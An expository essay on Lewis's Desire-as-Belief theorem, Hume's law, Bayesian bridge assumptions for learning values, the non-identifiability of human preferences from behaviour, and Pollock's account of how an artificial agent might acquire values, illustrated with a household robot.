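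Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the argument also works against weaker versions of the equation, on which desire is only proportional to belief, or close to it. The proof requires the agent to give some credence to all four possibilities, but as Williams (2010) remarks in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, a thesis has already failed if it holds only when the agent has ruled one of them out.

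The 1988 proof is harder and uses Jeffrey's rule for evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain. Such evidence changes the credence in Å according to a linear function and the desirability of A according to a ratio of two such functions, so the two do not stay equal. In Piller's version, the result is that no evidence could change both how likely the agent thinks A is and how much it wants A.

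Lewis gave an example of evidence that changes both how likely someone thinks an outcome is and how much they want it. Frederic knows that Stanley has often escaped the anger of some pirates by claiming to be an orphan, and then learns that Stanley is not an orphan. He now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley. He also thinks Stanley deserves it, so his desire for them to be angry grows stronger. Neither change is irrational. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi later added another negative result, stated in the title of their paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*. It also relies on Invariance.

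### Is Invariance true?

Invariance is false in Jeffrey's theory because a proposition's desirability approaches 0 as the agent becomes certain of it, as happened with the owner's sleep. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that Lewis's proof relies on a false premise that conflicts with the decision theory he was using. Invariance also fails if desirability measures what a person would give up to make something true, since nobody would give up anything for what she knows she already has.

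This reply is less helpful to an engineer than it seems. Williams derives Invariance from the assumption that each complete possible world has a fixed value. The desirability of A is then an average of those values, weighted by the agent's credences given A, and learning A doesn't change these weights. Invariance therefore holds for any robot whose designer assigns fixed values to outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves attribute its failure in Jeffrey's theory to where the zero of the scale is set. So their objection works against Lewis's proof as he stated it, but a robot with a fixed table of values still can't satisfy the simple thesis.

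Lewis had his own argument for Invariance. He thought that a complete world includes a complete hypothesis about what is good, so an agent can value the world by following that hypothesis, without consulting its own opinions. He imagined a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in everlasting agony, and he valued it highly, although he gave it negligible credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such worlds would have to include claims about their own goodness, and that accepting ordinary value propositions doesn't commit anyone to claims of that kind. For example, someone can think it would be good if it rained without having a view on whether it would be good if rain were good.

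Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggested using causal decision theory to avoid Lewis's conclusion. Jeffrey's V measures how welcome the news of A would be, whereas causal decision theorists measure how good things would be if the agent brought A about. Learning A can change this second value, so Lewis's proof no longer works.

Williams reconstructs the argument against equating desire with belief about what is good, replacing "after learning A" with "on the supposition that A were true". The original contradiction then returns for agents who already know the relevant chances or causes. One formulation of causal decision theory, which sets the probability of B on the supposition of A equal to the agent's credence in "if A were true, B would be true", avoids the contradiction.

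Williams thinks this formulation is a bad guide to action. In his example, a devil offers a game of many coin flips. The player goes to hell if every coin lands heads and gets two sweets otherwise, while anyone who refuses to play gets one sweet. On some theories of "if", it is true that if the agent played, the coins would not all land heads. An agent that accepted such a theory would give no weight to hell and would play for the extra sweet.

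### Keeping facts and values independent

Lewis's proof also assumes that the agent could learn "A or Å", which is partly about a fact and partly about value. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the contradiction disappears if an agent keeps the two apart. They treat each possible world as a pair, consisting of a factual state and an evaluative state, and multiply the probabilities:

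P(world) = P(factual state) × P(evaluative state)

The robot that was unsure about both urgency and wrongness had credences of this form. Its credence in "urgent, and a serious wrong" was 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. When the second call raises its credence in urgency to 0.63, its credence that waking him is a serious wrong stays at 0.5. If A is purely factual and Å purely evaluative, the two are independent however many facts the agent learns. The thesis and Invariance can then both be true.

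Many philosophers think that the facts about a situation determine what is good in it, which seems to rule out combining facts and values freely. Bradley and List answer that an agent that doesn't know the correct moral theory can still regard every combination as possible. They admit that separating facts from values may not always be feasible, and they think the thesis is most defensible for propositions that describe every factual detail of a world. For a proposition like "John comes to the party", an agent's desire may not match its belief that the proposition is good, because whether it is good depends on further facts.

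The construction makes the thesis consistent by preventing facts from ever bearing on values, which is a problem for an agent that has to learn about value. Suppose a reliable housekeeper says that nobody will wake the owner unless it would be good to do so. If the robot updates on the content of her statement, the second row of the table drops to zero. Its credence in Å given A becomes 1, while its credence in Å is only 0.571, so A and Å are no longer independent. If it updates only on the fact that she said it, its evaluative beliefs don't change, because that event is purely factual.

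Bradley and List would then give up Invariance. In their view, three claims cannot all be true: that desire for A is always belief in Å, that learning A never changes the desire for it, and that A and Å are sometimes correlated. Humeans reject the first claim, the third is false for agents who treat facts and values as independent, and anyone who allows correlations can drop the second. Bradley and List defend dropping the second with the example of a decathlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump. She would prefer a world whose standards of athleticism favour jumpers, but might prefer standards that favour sprinters if she learned that she was going to sprint well. The example shows that Invariance can fail, but the same trait would be alarming in a robot, which would prefer whichever moral standards approved of what it expected to happen.

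### Making the belief conditional

Huw Price proposed a smaller change, which Piller discusses along with Price's example. In the example, Price is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha and cares only about money. Her death would be good in his view only if there were no recession, because in a recession there would be nothing to inherit. She hates the idea of dying in a bear market and will try to stay alive if the economy is weak.

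Suppose a recession has a probability of 0.5, and the chance that she dies this year is 0.2 in a recession and 0.6 otherwise. His credence that her death would be good is then 0.5. But if she dies, the probability that there is no recession is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the news of her death has a desirability of 0.75. The simple thesis gives the wrong figure because it ignores what her death would reveal about the economy. Price's version gives the right one:

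V(A) = P(Å given A)

It also survives Lewis's proof. In the table above, the robot's credence in Å given A was 0.4 both before and after it learned "A or Å", so its desire for A would have stayed at 0.4.

Piller objects that people who believe our world is the best possible one think whatever happens is good, so they would have to assign a value of 1 to both A and its opposite, which he finds inconsistent. But each value depends on a different assumption about what happens, and it isn't obviously irrational to be indifferent between two outcomes that would each be good if they occurred.

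Lewis's own complaint was different. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Lewis argued that Price's thesis is a disguised form of one he called Desire by Necessity:

V(A) = P(G given A)

Here G is a single proposition, roughly that something objectively good happens. Lewis did not try to refute this thesis, and called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". He objected only that it was the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism, because rational agents with the same initial credences and the same evidence would all have to want the same things. That uniformity might be an advantage in artificial agents, for example to a manufacturer that wants its household robots to have the same desires.

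Campbell claims that the original thesis already has this conditional form. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good that H is true, so by the thesis H has a desirability of 1 and not-H has a desirability of 0. Averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, gives the tautology a desirability of P(H). If the agent conditionalises on A, the desirability of A must be P(H given A). By the thesis, this is also the credence in Å. If Campbell is right, Lewis begged the question by treating A and Å as two separate propositions, each with its own credence. Campbell lets H vary from one agent to another, so equally informed agents can want different things.

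No fixed proposition can play this role. Lewis had argued in 1976 that a proposition's probability cannot always match a conditional probability, and the proof given above can be adapted to show why. If P(Å) always equalled P(H given A), learning A would leave P(Å) unchanged, so Å would be independent of A. Learning "A or Å" would then break the equality. Campbell replies that this is not the argument Lewis used against Desire-as-Belief, and that the earlier result is controversial. Even so, an engineer can't rely on that result being wrong. She can have the robot calculate its credence in H given A whenever it needs a desire, but she can't store the answer as the credence of a separate sentence and expect ordinary conditionalisation to keep it correct.

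### Ann, Bob and degrees of goodness

The simple thesis also fails for a reason unrelated to Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine sailing with two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. They are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain that saving Bob would be good. They also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. If their credence that saving Ann would be good is 0.95, the thesis requires a credence of about 1.9 that saving both would be good, but credence cannot exceed 1.

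A defender might object that "twice as desirable" has no clear meaning because utilities have no natural zero, but the thesis supplies one. Saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if saving Ann for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving both and a 50% chance of saving neither. A defender could instead require less confidence that each rescue would be good. But with six friends in the water, nobody could then be more than one-sixth confident that saving a particular friend would be good.

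After pulling Ann out, most people would still risk a great deal to save Bob. This counts against a defender's possible reply that saving both is only slightly better than saving one. If the credence that saving one friend is good were 0.9, and the credence that saving both is good were 0.95, saving the second would add only about 5 per cent. The case is also a counterexample to causal versions of the thesis that allow only "good" and "not good".

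The simple thesis uses one number to represent both how sure the agent is that an outcome is good and how good the outcome would be. Non-cognitivists had the same problem when they tried to represent both certitude and importance by the strength of a desire. Making the credence conditional does not remove the problem. Under V(A) = P(G given A), an agent that wants to save two friends twice as much as it wants to save one can be at most half sure that things would be good if only one were saved. It should instead be sure that things would be half as good as if both were saved.

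Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the belief with an expectation. On his Desire-as-Expectation thesis, a rational agent desires things to a degree equal to their expected goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then:

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ given A)

For example, suppose the world is good to degree 0 if both friends drown, 1 if one survives and 2 if both do. If Bob has a 0.1 chance of surviving whatever happens to Ann, the desirability of saving Ann is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the desirability of saving both is 2. The agent can be certain throughout that saving Ann would be good.

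Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this thesis. They disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Piller asks how anti-Humeans can then state their distinctive claim, if not by something like Desire-as-Belief. Broome's answer is that anti-Humeans think we sometimes act without any desires except those that result from beliefs alone. The equation allows this but doesn't require it.

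### Value propositions that move

Bradley and Stefánsson show that Desire-as-Expectation follows from Jeffrey's formula once the agent has sorted worlds by their goodness. This creates a puzzle, because learning A usually changes V(A) in Jeffrey's theory but can't change credences already conditional on A. The right-hand side of Broome's equation therefore seems fixed.

Their solution is that the propositions Gᵢ change with the robot's credences. When the robot had credence 0.5 that the owner would sleep, his sleeping had a desirability of 2, so worlds where he slept belonged to G₂. When the robot becomes certain that he is asleep, the desirability falls to 0, and the same worlds move to G₀. Only the zero point of the scale has moved, so "The world is good to degree 2" now picks out a different set of worlds, although the robot still thinks that sleeping is better than waking by 4.

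They use the same idea to rescue a version of Desire-as-Belief. If Åᵢ is the proposition that A is good to degree i, the general thesis is:

V(A) = Σ i × P(Åᵢ)

It would be natural to set the credence in Åᵢ equal to the credence in Gᵢ given A. Broome resisted this because Lewis's result about conditional probabilities rules out this equality for fixed propositions. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the result does not apply because Åᵢ, like Gᵢ, is not fixed.

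Piller reaches a similar view with a different argument. Suppose the robot is certain that its credence in urgency is 0.3, and the second call changes that credence to 0.63. The robot should now be certain that its credence is 0.63. Conditionalisation can't normally overturn a certainty, but here the robot revises its belief because the credence it describes has changed, not because the robot has discovered an error. Piller argues that beliefs about degrees of goodness behave in the same way, because degrees of goodness are expectations. This need not make value subjective, since a lottery ticket becomes more valuable when it wins, whatever anyone thinks.

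Hájek and Pettit point out that Lewis's thesis requires a single Å for each A, whatever the agent's credences and desires. They propose letting Å depend on the agent's state, much as the reference of "here" depends on where the speaker is. After the robot learns "A or Å", its credence in the old Å is 0.571, but another proposition whose credence matches its desire for A can serve as the new Å.

Lewis anticipated this reply and wrote, "It's too easy, and no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory." If the only requirement is that the numbers match, almost any proposition would qualify. A robot that wants the owner to sleep to degree 0.4 and has credence 0.4 that it will rain tomorrow could use "it will rain tomorrow" as its value proposition.

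Hájek and Pettit agree that the reply needs a theory of what "good" or "right" means, and think several existing theories would work. On one kind of subjectivism, "A is good" means that the speaker approves of A. On another view, the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness given the agent's own credences, so what "right" refers to changes when those credences change. "Rational" clearly works this way, since what is rational for an agent depends on what it believes.

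The usual objection is that such theories make disagreement impossible. If the owner says that waking him is bad and the robot says that it is good, each is describing their own attitudes, and both may be correct. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that somebody is mistaken. That assumption is much less safe between a person and a robot.

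For a designer, the more basic problem is that a belief about the robot's own attitudes can't correct those attitudes. Consider the designer who typed 4 when she meant 40. If "waking him is bad to degree 4" means only that it is bad to that degree according to the robot's present values, the robot's belief is true and the robot has found no mistake. The shift that Bradley and Stefánsson need is milder, because it can change the numbers attached to worlds without changing their ranking.

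### What a designer can build

Lewis's theorem rules out a tempting design in which the robot gives credences to sentences such as "it would be good to wake him", updates these credences by conditionalisation like any others, and uses them directly as the strengths of its desires. If the robot's values for complete worlds are fixed, its credences and desires will no longer match once it learns certain mixed statements. The design would be poor even without this problem. As the case of Ann and Bob shows, a robot that is certain two outcomes are good could not want one twice as much as the other.

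The theorem permits a robot whose wants all come from its beliefs. It has credences over combinations of facts and value hypotheses, and each hypothesis specifies how good every outcome would be if it were true. The robot calculates the expected goodness of each act and stores no other measure of desire. After the second call, with its credence in "a serious wrong" at 0.5, waking the owner is worth 6.3 − 0.5 × 8 = 2.3, so the robot wakes him. If an argument raised that credence to 0.9, waking him would be worth 6.3 − 0.9 × 8 = −0.9, and the robot would let him sleep. This robot can't be certain that waking him is a serious wrong and still give the act a desirability of 10, unless some other hypothesis or fact justifies that figure.

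The robot can also answer questions about value. When the owner asks how good it would be to wake him, the robot should calculate the answer from its present credences instead of looking up a stored sentence. The designer does not have to follow Bradley and List in making facts and values independent. If the robot's credences link the two, the housekeeper's remark can change its view of whether waking him is wrong, and therefore the expected goodness of waking him.

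This robot's rule of choosing the act with the highest expected goodness is still not a belief. The malicious neighbour's copy could again have the same credences and choose the act with the lowest. A Humean can say that the rule is the robot's one real desire, an anti-Humean can say that following it is just what being rational consists in, and Lewis's theorem is compatible with both views.

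## Why factual evidence does not settle a value judgement

A robot whose desires all come from its beliefs about value needs a way to get those beliefs right. The household robot gave a credence of 0.5 to "waking him is a serious wrong", and the second call did not change this. If David Hume was right that facts alone cannot establish a value judgement, the robot could record every sound in the house for a year and still not learn whether waking him is a serious wrong.

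### Hume's law and Prior's counterexamples

Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers now use "Hume's law" for the principle that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. "Waking him will make him tired" does not imply "I ought not to wake him" unless we add a premise such as "I ought not to make people tired", which is not purely factual.

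In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior found a surprisingly simple objection. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, presents it as a pair of inferences:

1. Tea is popular in England. So either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
2. Tea is not popular in England. Either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

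Both inferences are valid, and both contain the same "either … or" sentence. If that sentence is moral, inference 1 leads from a fact to a moral conclusion. If it is not moral, inference 2 leads from two nonmoral premises to a moral conclusion. Hume's law seems to be false either way.

The trick would not help a robot. If the robot believes the phone rang, it can conclude "either the phone rang or I ought not to wake him", but that gives it no reason to let him sleep. If it later finds the phone did not ring, it can't make inference 2, because it has lost its only reason for believing the "either … or" sentence.

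Several philosophers have therefore tried to restate the law so that it excludes such cases. Pigden's 1989 version relies on the fact that inference 1 stays valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs". He proved that moral words can always be replaced like this if they appear in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises. His proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word rather than a logical one like "not", so he has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result without that assumption.

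Brown (2015), in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, argues that the law is ambiguous. He accepts that Prior refuted the version that requires at least one premise to be moral, but defends the version that requires the premises to be moral when taken together. Brown compares this to giving offence. Neither "you are either a genius or an idiot" nor "you are no genius" is offensive by itself, but anyone who says both has called you an idiot. In the same way, the premises of inference 2 make a moral claim only in combination. Oddly, this solution means Brown has to deny that "all Australians are morally depraved" is moral, because combining it with "no Australians are morally depraved" yields only "there are no Australians", which is not moral. He thinks the first sentence seems moral only because people who say it usually imply that some Australians are morally depraved, which is a moral claim.

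Russell's version keeps the facts fixed and varies the norms. In standard deontic logic, something ought to be true if it is true in every ideal world. Changing which worlds count as ideal never affects whether tea is popular, but it can affect whether anyone ought to be shot. Russell proved that premises such changes cannot affect never imply a conclusion they can affect, unless the premises guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds are ideal, as in inference 1.

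None of this shows that value judgements aren't about facts. Russell used the same method to prove that claims about the past do not imply claims about the future, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about the future. The law is also compatible with the common view that the facts about a situation determine what is good in it. As Pigden points out, a statement linking facts to a value might be necessarily true without being true by logic alone.

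### The same gap in credences

Hume's law is about proof, but the robot can act on evidence that falls short of proof. A second call was enough to make it wake the owner, even though it never had proof that the message was urgent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence bears on hypotheses through how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. For two rival hypotheses, conditionalisation gives:

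new Cr(H₁) / new Cr(H₂) = [Cr(H₁) / Cr(H₂)] × [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)]

Let H₁ be "waking him is bad" and H₂ be "waking him is not bad". Suppose the robot considers every possible observation, including complaints and yawns, equally likely under H₁ and H₂. The likelihood ratio is then always 1. If the robot starts with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, it will still have 0.5 in each after a million observations.

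The calculation assumes that confidence in a value judgement behaves like a probability. *Moral Bayesianism* describes experiments on whether people's moral confidence is additive, meaning that when A and B can't both be true, their confidence in "A or B" equals their confidence in A plus their confidence in B. In this respect, degrees of moral judgement were more like degrees of belief than degrees of desire.

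Whether the owner complains presumably depends on how tired he is, how much he dislikes being woken and how freely he speaks his mind. Once the robot has taken all that into account, a complaint seems no more likely if waking him is bad than if it isn't. Bradley and List's agents treat facts and values as independent, so they consider every fact equally likely whichever value judgements are true.

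Evidence can change the robot's credence only if the robot makes a bridge assumption, which links observable facts to value. Suppose it assumes that the owner will complain with probability 0.6 if waking him is bad and 0.2 if it is not. One complaint then raises its credence that waking him is bad from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9.

Evidential support works in both directions. If the owner's complaints are evidence that waking him is bad, then learning that waking him is bad should make the robot expect more complaints. When its credence that waking him is bad is 0.5, the robot expects a complaint with probability 0.4. If a philosophical argument raised that credence to 0.9, the probability would rise to 0.56, although the robot had learned nothing new about the owner. Basl and Coons's *Ought to Is* discusses the general puzzle. Evaluations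 don't seem to be evidence about matters such as the climate or the effects of gun control, and treating them as evidence looks like wishful thinking. But anyone who completely rules out evaluations as evidence for facts must also deny that facts can be evidence for evaluations.

### What supports the bridge?

The bridge assumption might be a factual claim about people, such as "the owner is three times as likely to complain about things he dislikes as about things he doesn't". The robot could check this by asking him or watching how he behaves. But one complaint would then raise only the robot's credence that he dislikes being woken (to 0.75), which is a factual belief about what he values.

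To conclude "waking him is bad", the robot also needs a premise like "it is bad to do things to people that they dislike". This premise is evaluative, and it isn't obviously true, since people dislike dental treatment and fair criticism. To support it, the robot needs another evaluative claim, even if it also cites further facts, and that claim needs support as well.

The robot might treat the bridge as another uncertain hypothesis and test it against the evidence. Suppose it has credence 0.5 in the original bridge. If that bridge is false, it assumes the owner's complaint rate is equally likely to be 60 per cent or 20 per cent, whether or not waking him is bad. Any run of complaints is then equally likely with or without the bridge, so the robot's credence in the bridge stays at 0.5. One complaint raises its credence that waking him is bad to 0.625, but further complaints can't raise it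 above 0.75, because half of the robot's credence is in a hypothesis on which complaints are irrelevant to whether waking him is bad.

Spizzirri's objection to assistance games applies equally to models trained on people's preferences between pairs of outputs, no matter how many comparisons developers collect.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Even the factual claim about what the owner dislikes is less certain than it looks, because his behaviour depends on both what he wants and how well he pursues it.

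Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's policy, π, specifies what he does in every situation. His reward function, R, represents what he wants. His planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all his rationality and all his biases. A planner and a reward function together fit the person if p(R) = π. They assume the best case for an observer, in which it already knows the whole policy and so can predict everything the person would do.

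Suppose that every evening the owner asks the robot to wake him at six, and every morning at six he sends it away. These three splits fit his behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot serving that reward should do at six |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: he does these two things whatever his rewards are | Every action scores 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to him |
| Greedy: he takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Asking and sending it away score 1, and other actions score 0 | Leave when he tells it to |
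| Anti-greedy: he takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Asking and sending it away score −1, and other actions score 0 | Get him out of bed |

All three look absurd as descriptions of a person. Most people would say he wants to be up at six but is too drowsy to act on it. Others might say he prefers to sleep and is too optimistic in the evening about getting up. The robot needs to know which is right before it can decide whether to come back at 6:05.

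Every reward function R is compatible with the owner's behaviour π, because some planner ignores R and produces π anyway. This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones in reward learning, some of which disappear when the observer watches the person in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible total reward. It implies that, whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the owner's behaviour.

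The robot could learn from the owner's refusal to be woken for a parcel only because its designer had supplied a planner. With β set to 1, the robot's credence that waking him has a disutility of 4 rose after the refusal from 0.5 to 0.77. If she had set β to −1, so that the robot assumed he tends to choose what is worse for him, the same refusal would have lowered that credence to 0.14.

### Does simplicity select the right split?

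Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, although scientists usually choose this way between theories that fit their data. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few lines added to the shortest program for any pair that fits the owner can apply the planner to the reward function to obtain his policy, then repackage that policy as one of the splits in the table. For the greedy split, the new reward function gives 1 to the action his policy selects. The three splits are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

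Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible split is considerably more complex, because it has to include the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, so a sensible planner would need to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person. They call this part of the argument a conjecture, and it is the weaker part. The sensible split can be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the owner's behaviour, if his brain contains something like wants and a flawed way of pursuing them. The splits in the table would then be slightly more complex than the sensible one.

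The argument may also prove too much, since a similar argument applies to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is useless. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. An absurd alternative has no initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and it too is only slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. However, physicists can often test rival laws by running another experiment. The robot can already predict all of the owner's behaviour, so observing more of it would not help the robot work out which of his actions are mistakes.

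A harder problem for simplicity is that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. The sensible split therefore has a reversed version of almost the same complexity, in which the owner wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Even a small difference in complexity could matter, because on a standard simplicity prior, a hypothesis that takes ten extra bits to write is about a thousand times less probable. But such a small difference may depend on the programming language used to measure it. The reversed version could be shorter in an unusual language, and we can't tell from the owner's behaviour which language to use.

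### Proposed ways around the result

Armstrong and Mindermann consider examining a person's internal workings as well as their behaviour. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or want to flatter Bob and think, from how confidently he plays, that she will lose. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it called when it estimated a high chance of winning or a low one. But the engineer would have to be right that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

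Most later work supplies the missing assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes attempts to make models of human behaviour more accurate by manually adding information about that behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies people who give feedback on events they can only partly see. It proves that under certain conditions a learner can recover their reward function up to an added constant, in some cases without knowing what they saw. The proof assumes that people choose Boltzmann-rationally and that their beliefs depend on events in a suitable way.

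An observer may also be wrong about what a person believes. If the owner sends the robot away at six, he may want to sleep, or he may wrongly believe it is Sunday. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from rewards to world-models, which behaviour also determines only partly. The paper works out what can still be predicted about an agent's actions in a new environment, given everything its past behaviour leaves open.

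Another suggestion is to learn the assumptions themselves from people. *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda, points out that the method for learning them would need assumptions of its own. Each extra level of learning seems to gain something but leaves a new problem at the next level. The agenda gives language as a hopeful example, because children learn to distinguish correct usage from common usage even though they hear plenty of mistakes and nobody can give them a complete list of rules. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly note that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. Since their theorem applies to people too, they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

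These assumptions would let the robot learn what its owner wants, but not whether it is good for him to have what he wants. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly separates the epistemic problem of learning what people want from the normative problem of deciding what an AI system should aim at.

### Can a bridge be reasonable without proof?

Moral naturalists think that goodness and badness are part of the natural world and have observable effects. The badness of waking the owner might just be the distress it causes, which the robot could measure. This view is compatible with Hume's law. Pigden's *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989) defends a version of the law as a claim about logic, and separates it from the claim that moral judgements are made true by special non-natural properties. Two terms can refer to the same thing without a logical rule connecting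 them, in the same way that "this is water" does not follow by logic alone from "this is H₂O", even though water is H₂O.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that observations can support moral claims. Ballivian (2020), in *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?*, discusses her example of Ted, for whom a surprising observation about someone called Jan counts against the view that inter-racial marriage is morally problematic. The observation counts against that view only because of Ted's other beliefs, such as those about Jan's moral character. McGrath replies that observations also need background beliefs to support atomic theory. This is a fair defence of Ted, who already has moral beliefs. But a robot that starts with none can't learn in the way he does, and a designer who tells it that badness is distress has supplied a premise that links facts to values.

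In *A Refutation of Hume's Law*, Friedman suggests a test of whether people can perceive moral facts that does not start from anyone's particular moral beliefs. Widespread moral agreement might exist because certain beliefs helped people to reproduce or societies to survive. If a widely shared belief had done neither, the agreement would be some evidence that people can perceive moral facts. Friedman does not claim to have found such a belief. The test challenges the claim that no observation can bear on value, but it does not refute Hume's law, because it would provide evidence rather than proof. It still assumes that agreement is more likely if people perceive moral facts than if they all share the same mistake.

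*The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions* bases its argument on the track record of the ways people form beliefs. Suppose careful reflection gives the right answer to nine out of ten factual questions that we can check. If people also use careful reflection to reach moral beliefs, we might infer that about nine in ten of those beliefs are true. This inference is inductive, so it does not violate Hume's law. But the sample contains no moral questions, and an error theorist will say that reflection fails on all of them.

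Other philosophers think some moral knowledge is a priori, meaning it does not depend on observation. According to The Information Philosopher's *H. A. Prichard*, Prichard argued in 1912 that our duties are self-evident, and that looking for a proof of them is as futile as looking for an ultimate justification of knowledge. In Bayesian terms, the bridge could then have a high probability before any evidence arrives. If Prichard is right, this would answer the sceptic, but a designer would still have to decide which of the claims that seem self-evident to people the robot should be given.

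Prichard's comparison with knowledge in general is perhaps the strongest reply. Everything anyone has seen is equally probable under "the sun rises every day" and "the sun has risen every day until now but will not rise tomorrow", so past sunrises cannot change the ratio of our credences in the two hypotheses. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because we initially gave the second hypothesis a very low credence.

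Tomorrow's observations will distinguish between these hypotheses, but without a bridge, the robot cannot learn from any observation whether waking him is bad. Some ordinary beliefs cannot be settled by observation either. If the world had come into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, everything would look exactly as it does now, yet it is reasonable to believe that last year happened. A value judgement could be reasonable in the same way, but whether it was would depend on the agent's starting credences. A robot built with the reverse bridge, on which complaints are three times as likely if waking him is harmless, would have a credence of only 0.1 that waking him is bad after two complaints, compared with 0.9 for the original robot. Most people would say that the second robot had started from an absurd assumption, but it could not discover this from any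 recording made in the house.

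## What could justify an agent's evaluative beliefs

A robot that takes complaints as a sign that waking people is harmless won't learn otherwise by hearing more complaints. If its starting assumption is worse than another robot's, it must be worse for some reason other than observation. Work on artificial agents and in moral philosophy offers four candidates for that reason: the agent's own likes and dislikes, a short list of fixed principles, the coherence of its judgements with one another, and a willingness to accept correction of any part of its reasoning.

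### Pollock's loop between beliefs and likings

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock asks where an artificial agent could get its values. He pictures an agent that forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as it believes it to be, plans how to change what it dislikes, and acts on those plans. Its actions change the world, it forms new beliefs, and the cycle repeats. Pollock calls this the doxastic-conative loop, after the Greek for belief and the Latin for striving.

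The agent needs numbers for its values because it has to weigh them by probabilities. Numbers also take far less memory than a ranking. By Pollock's estimate, ranking all the situations that matter to a person would take at least 2^300 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. A table of numbers could need only about 300, because the agent can assume that values add up unless the table has an entry for the combination. If waking the owner is worth −4 and delivering an urgent message is worth 10, doing both is worth 6. Suppose the table also has entries of −9 for waking him when he is ill and −6 for waking him when a guest is asleep next door. If he is ill and a guest is asleep next door, the agent adds −9 and −6, then subtracts one −4 to avoid counting the basic harm twice, and gets −11.

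Pollock thinks the agent can't derive these entries from its factual beliefs, because nobody has plausibly explained how an agent could learn about objective goods. The designer can't type them all in either, because a robot that values democracy needs the concept of democracy, and it can hardly have that concept without knowing a great deal about the world. So the agent must build its table from some more basic kind of value as it learns.

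Pollock describes a woman who longs to travel abroad and eventually can afford to. The flights bore her, she hates the food, and being among strangers frightens her. Her desire was a mistake because it rested on a false expectation. For some years she may go on sincerely saying that she likes foreign travel, which is also a mistake, because she hasn't noticed that she never enjoys it. How much she likes her situation at a given moment is different, because this feeling doesn't predict anything. Pollock calls it situation-liking and thinks people's evaluations must ultimately be judged against it.

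Each entry in the table is then a prediction of the total change in situation-liking that something will cause. Suppose the robot has woken the owner ten times. Eight times, its situation-liking fell by 1 unit for five minutes, and the other two times it stayed the same. The expected total change is 0.8 × (−5) = −4. The designer used to type in this figure, but the robot has now worked it out from experience and can revise it.

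The robot shouldn't always trust its likings. Pollock uses Robert Nozick's example of an experience machine, which can make people believe whatever they choose. The machine could make Pollock very content by convincing him that he had constructed a unified theory of physics, but he wants to actually construct one. He concludes that liking a situation is a reason to value it, but that this reason no longer holds if the liking depended on a false belief. The agent should then use the liking it would have had if it had known the facts. If the robot's liking fell because it mistook a snore for a groan, it should record a change of 0 for that night.

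Pollock claims that engineers could build such an agent, and finds it hard to see what else would work in an unrestricted environment. The robot could easily detect how much it likes something, but giving it suitable likings is harder. A designer can build in responses to internal states, such as hunger in an animal or a low battery in a robot, and to a few simple shapes, as evolution seems to have done with the field mouse's fear of a hawk's shadow. The agent has to come to like everything else through conditioning, which means repeated association with those states and shapes. Pollock admits that conditioning is a crude tool, and leaves open how a designer could use it to get the agent she wants.

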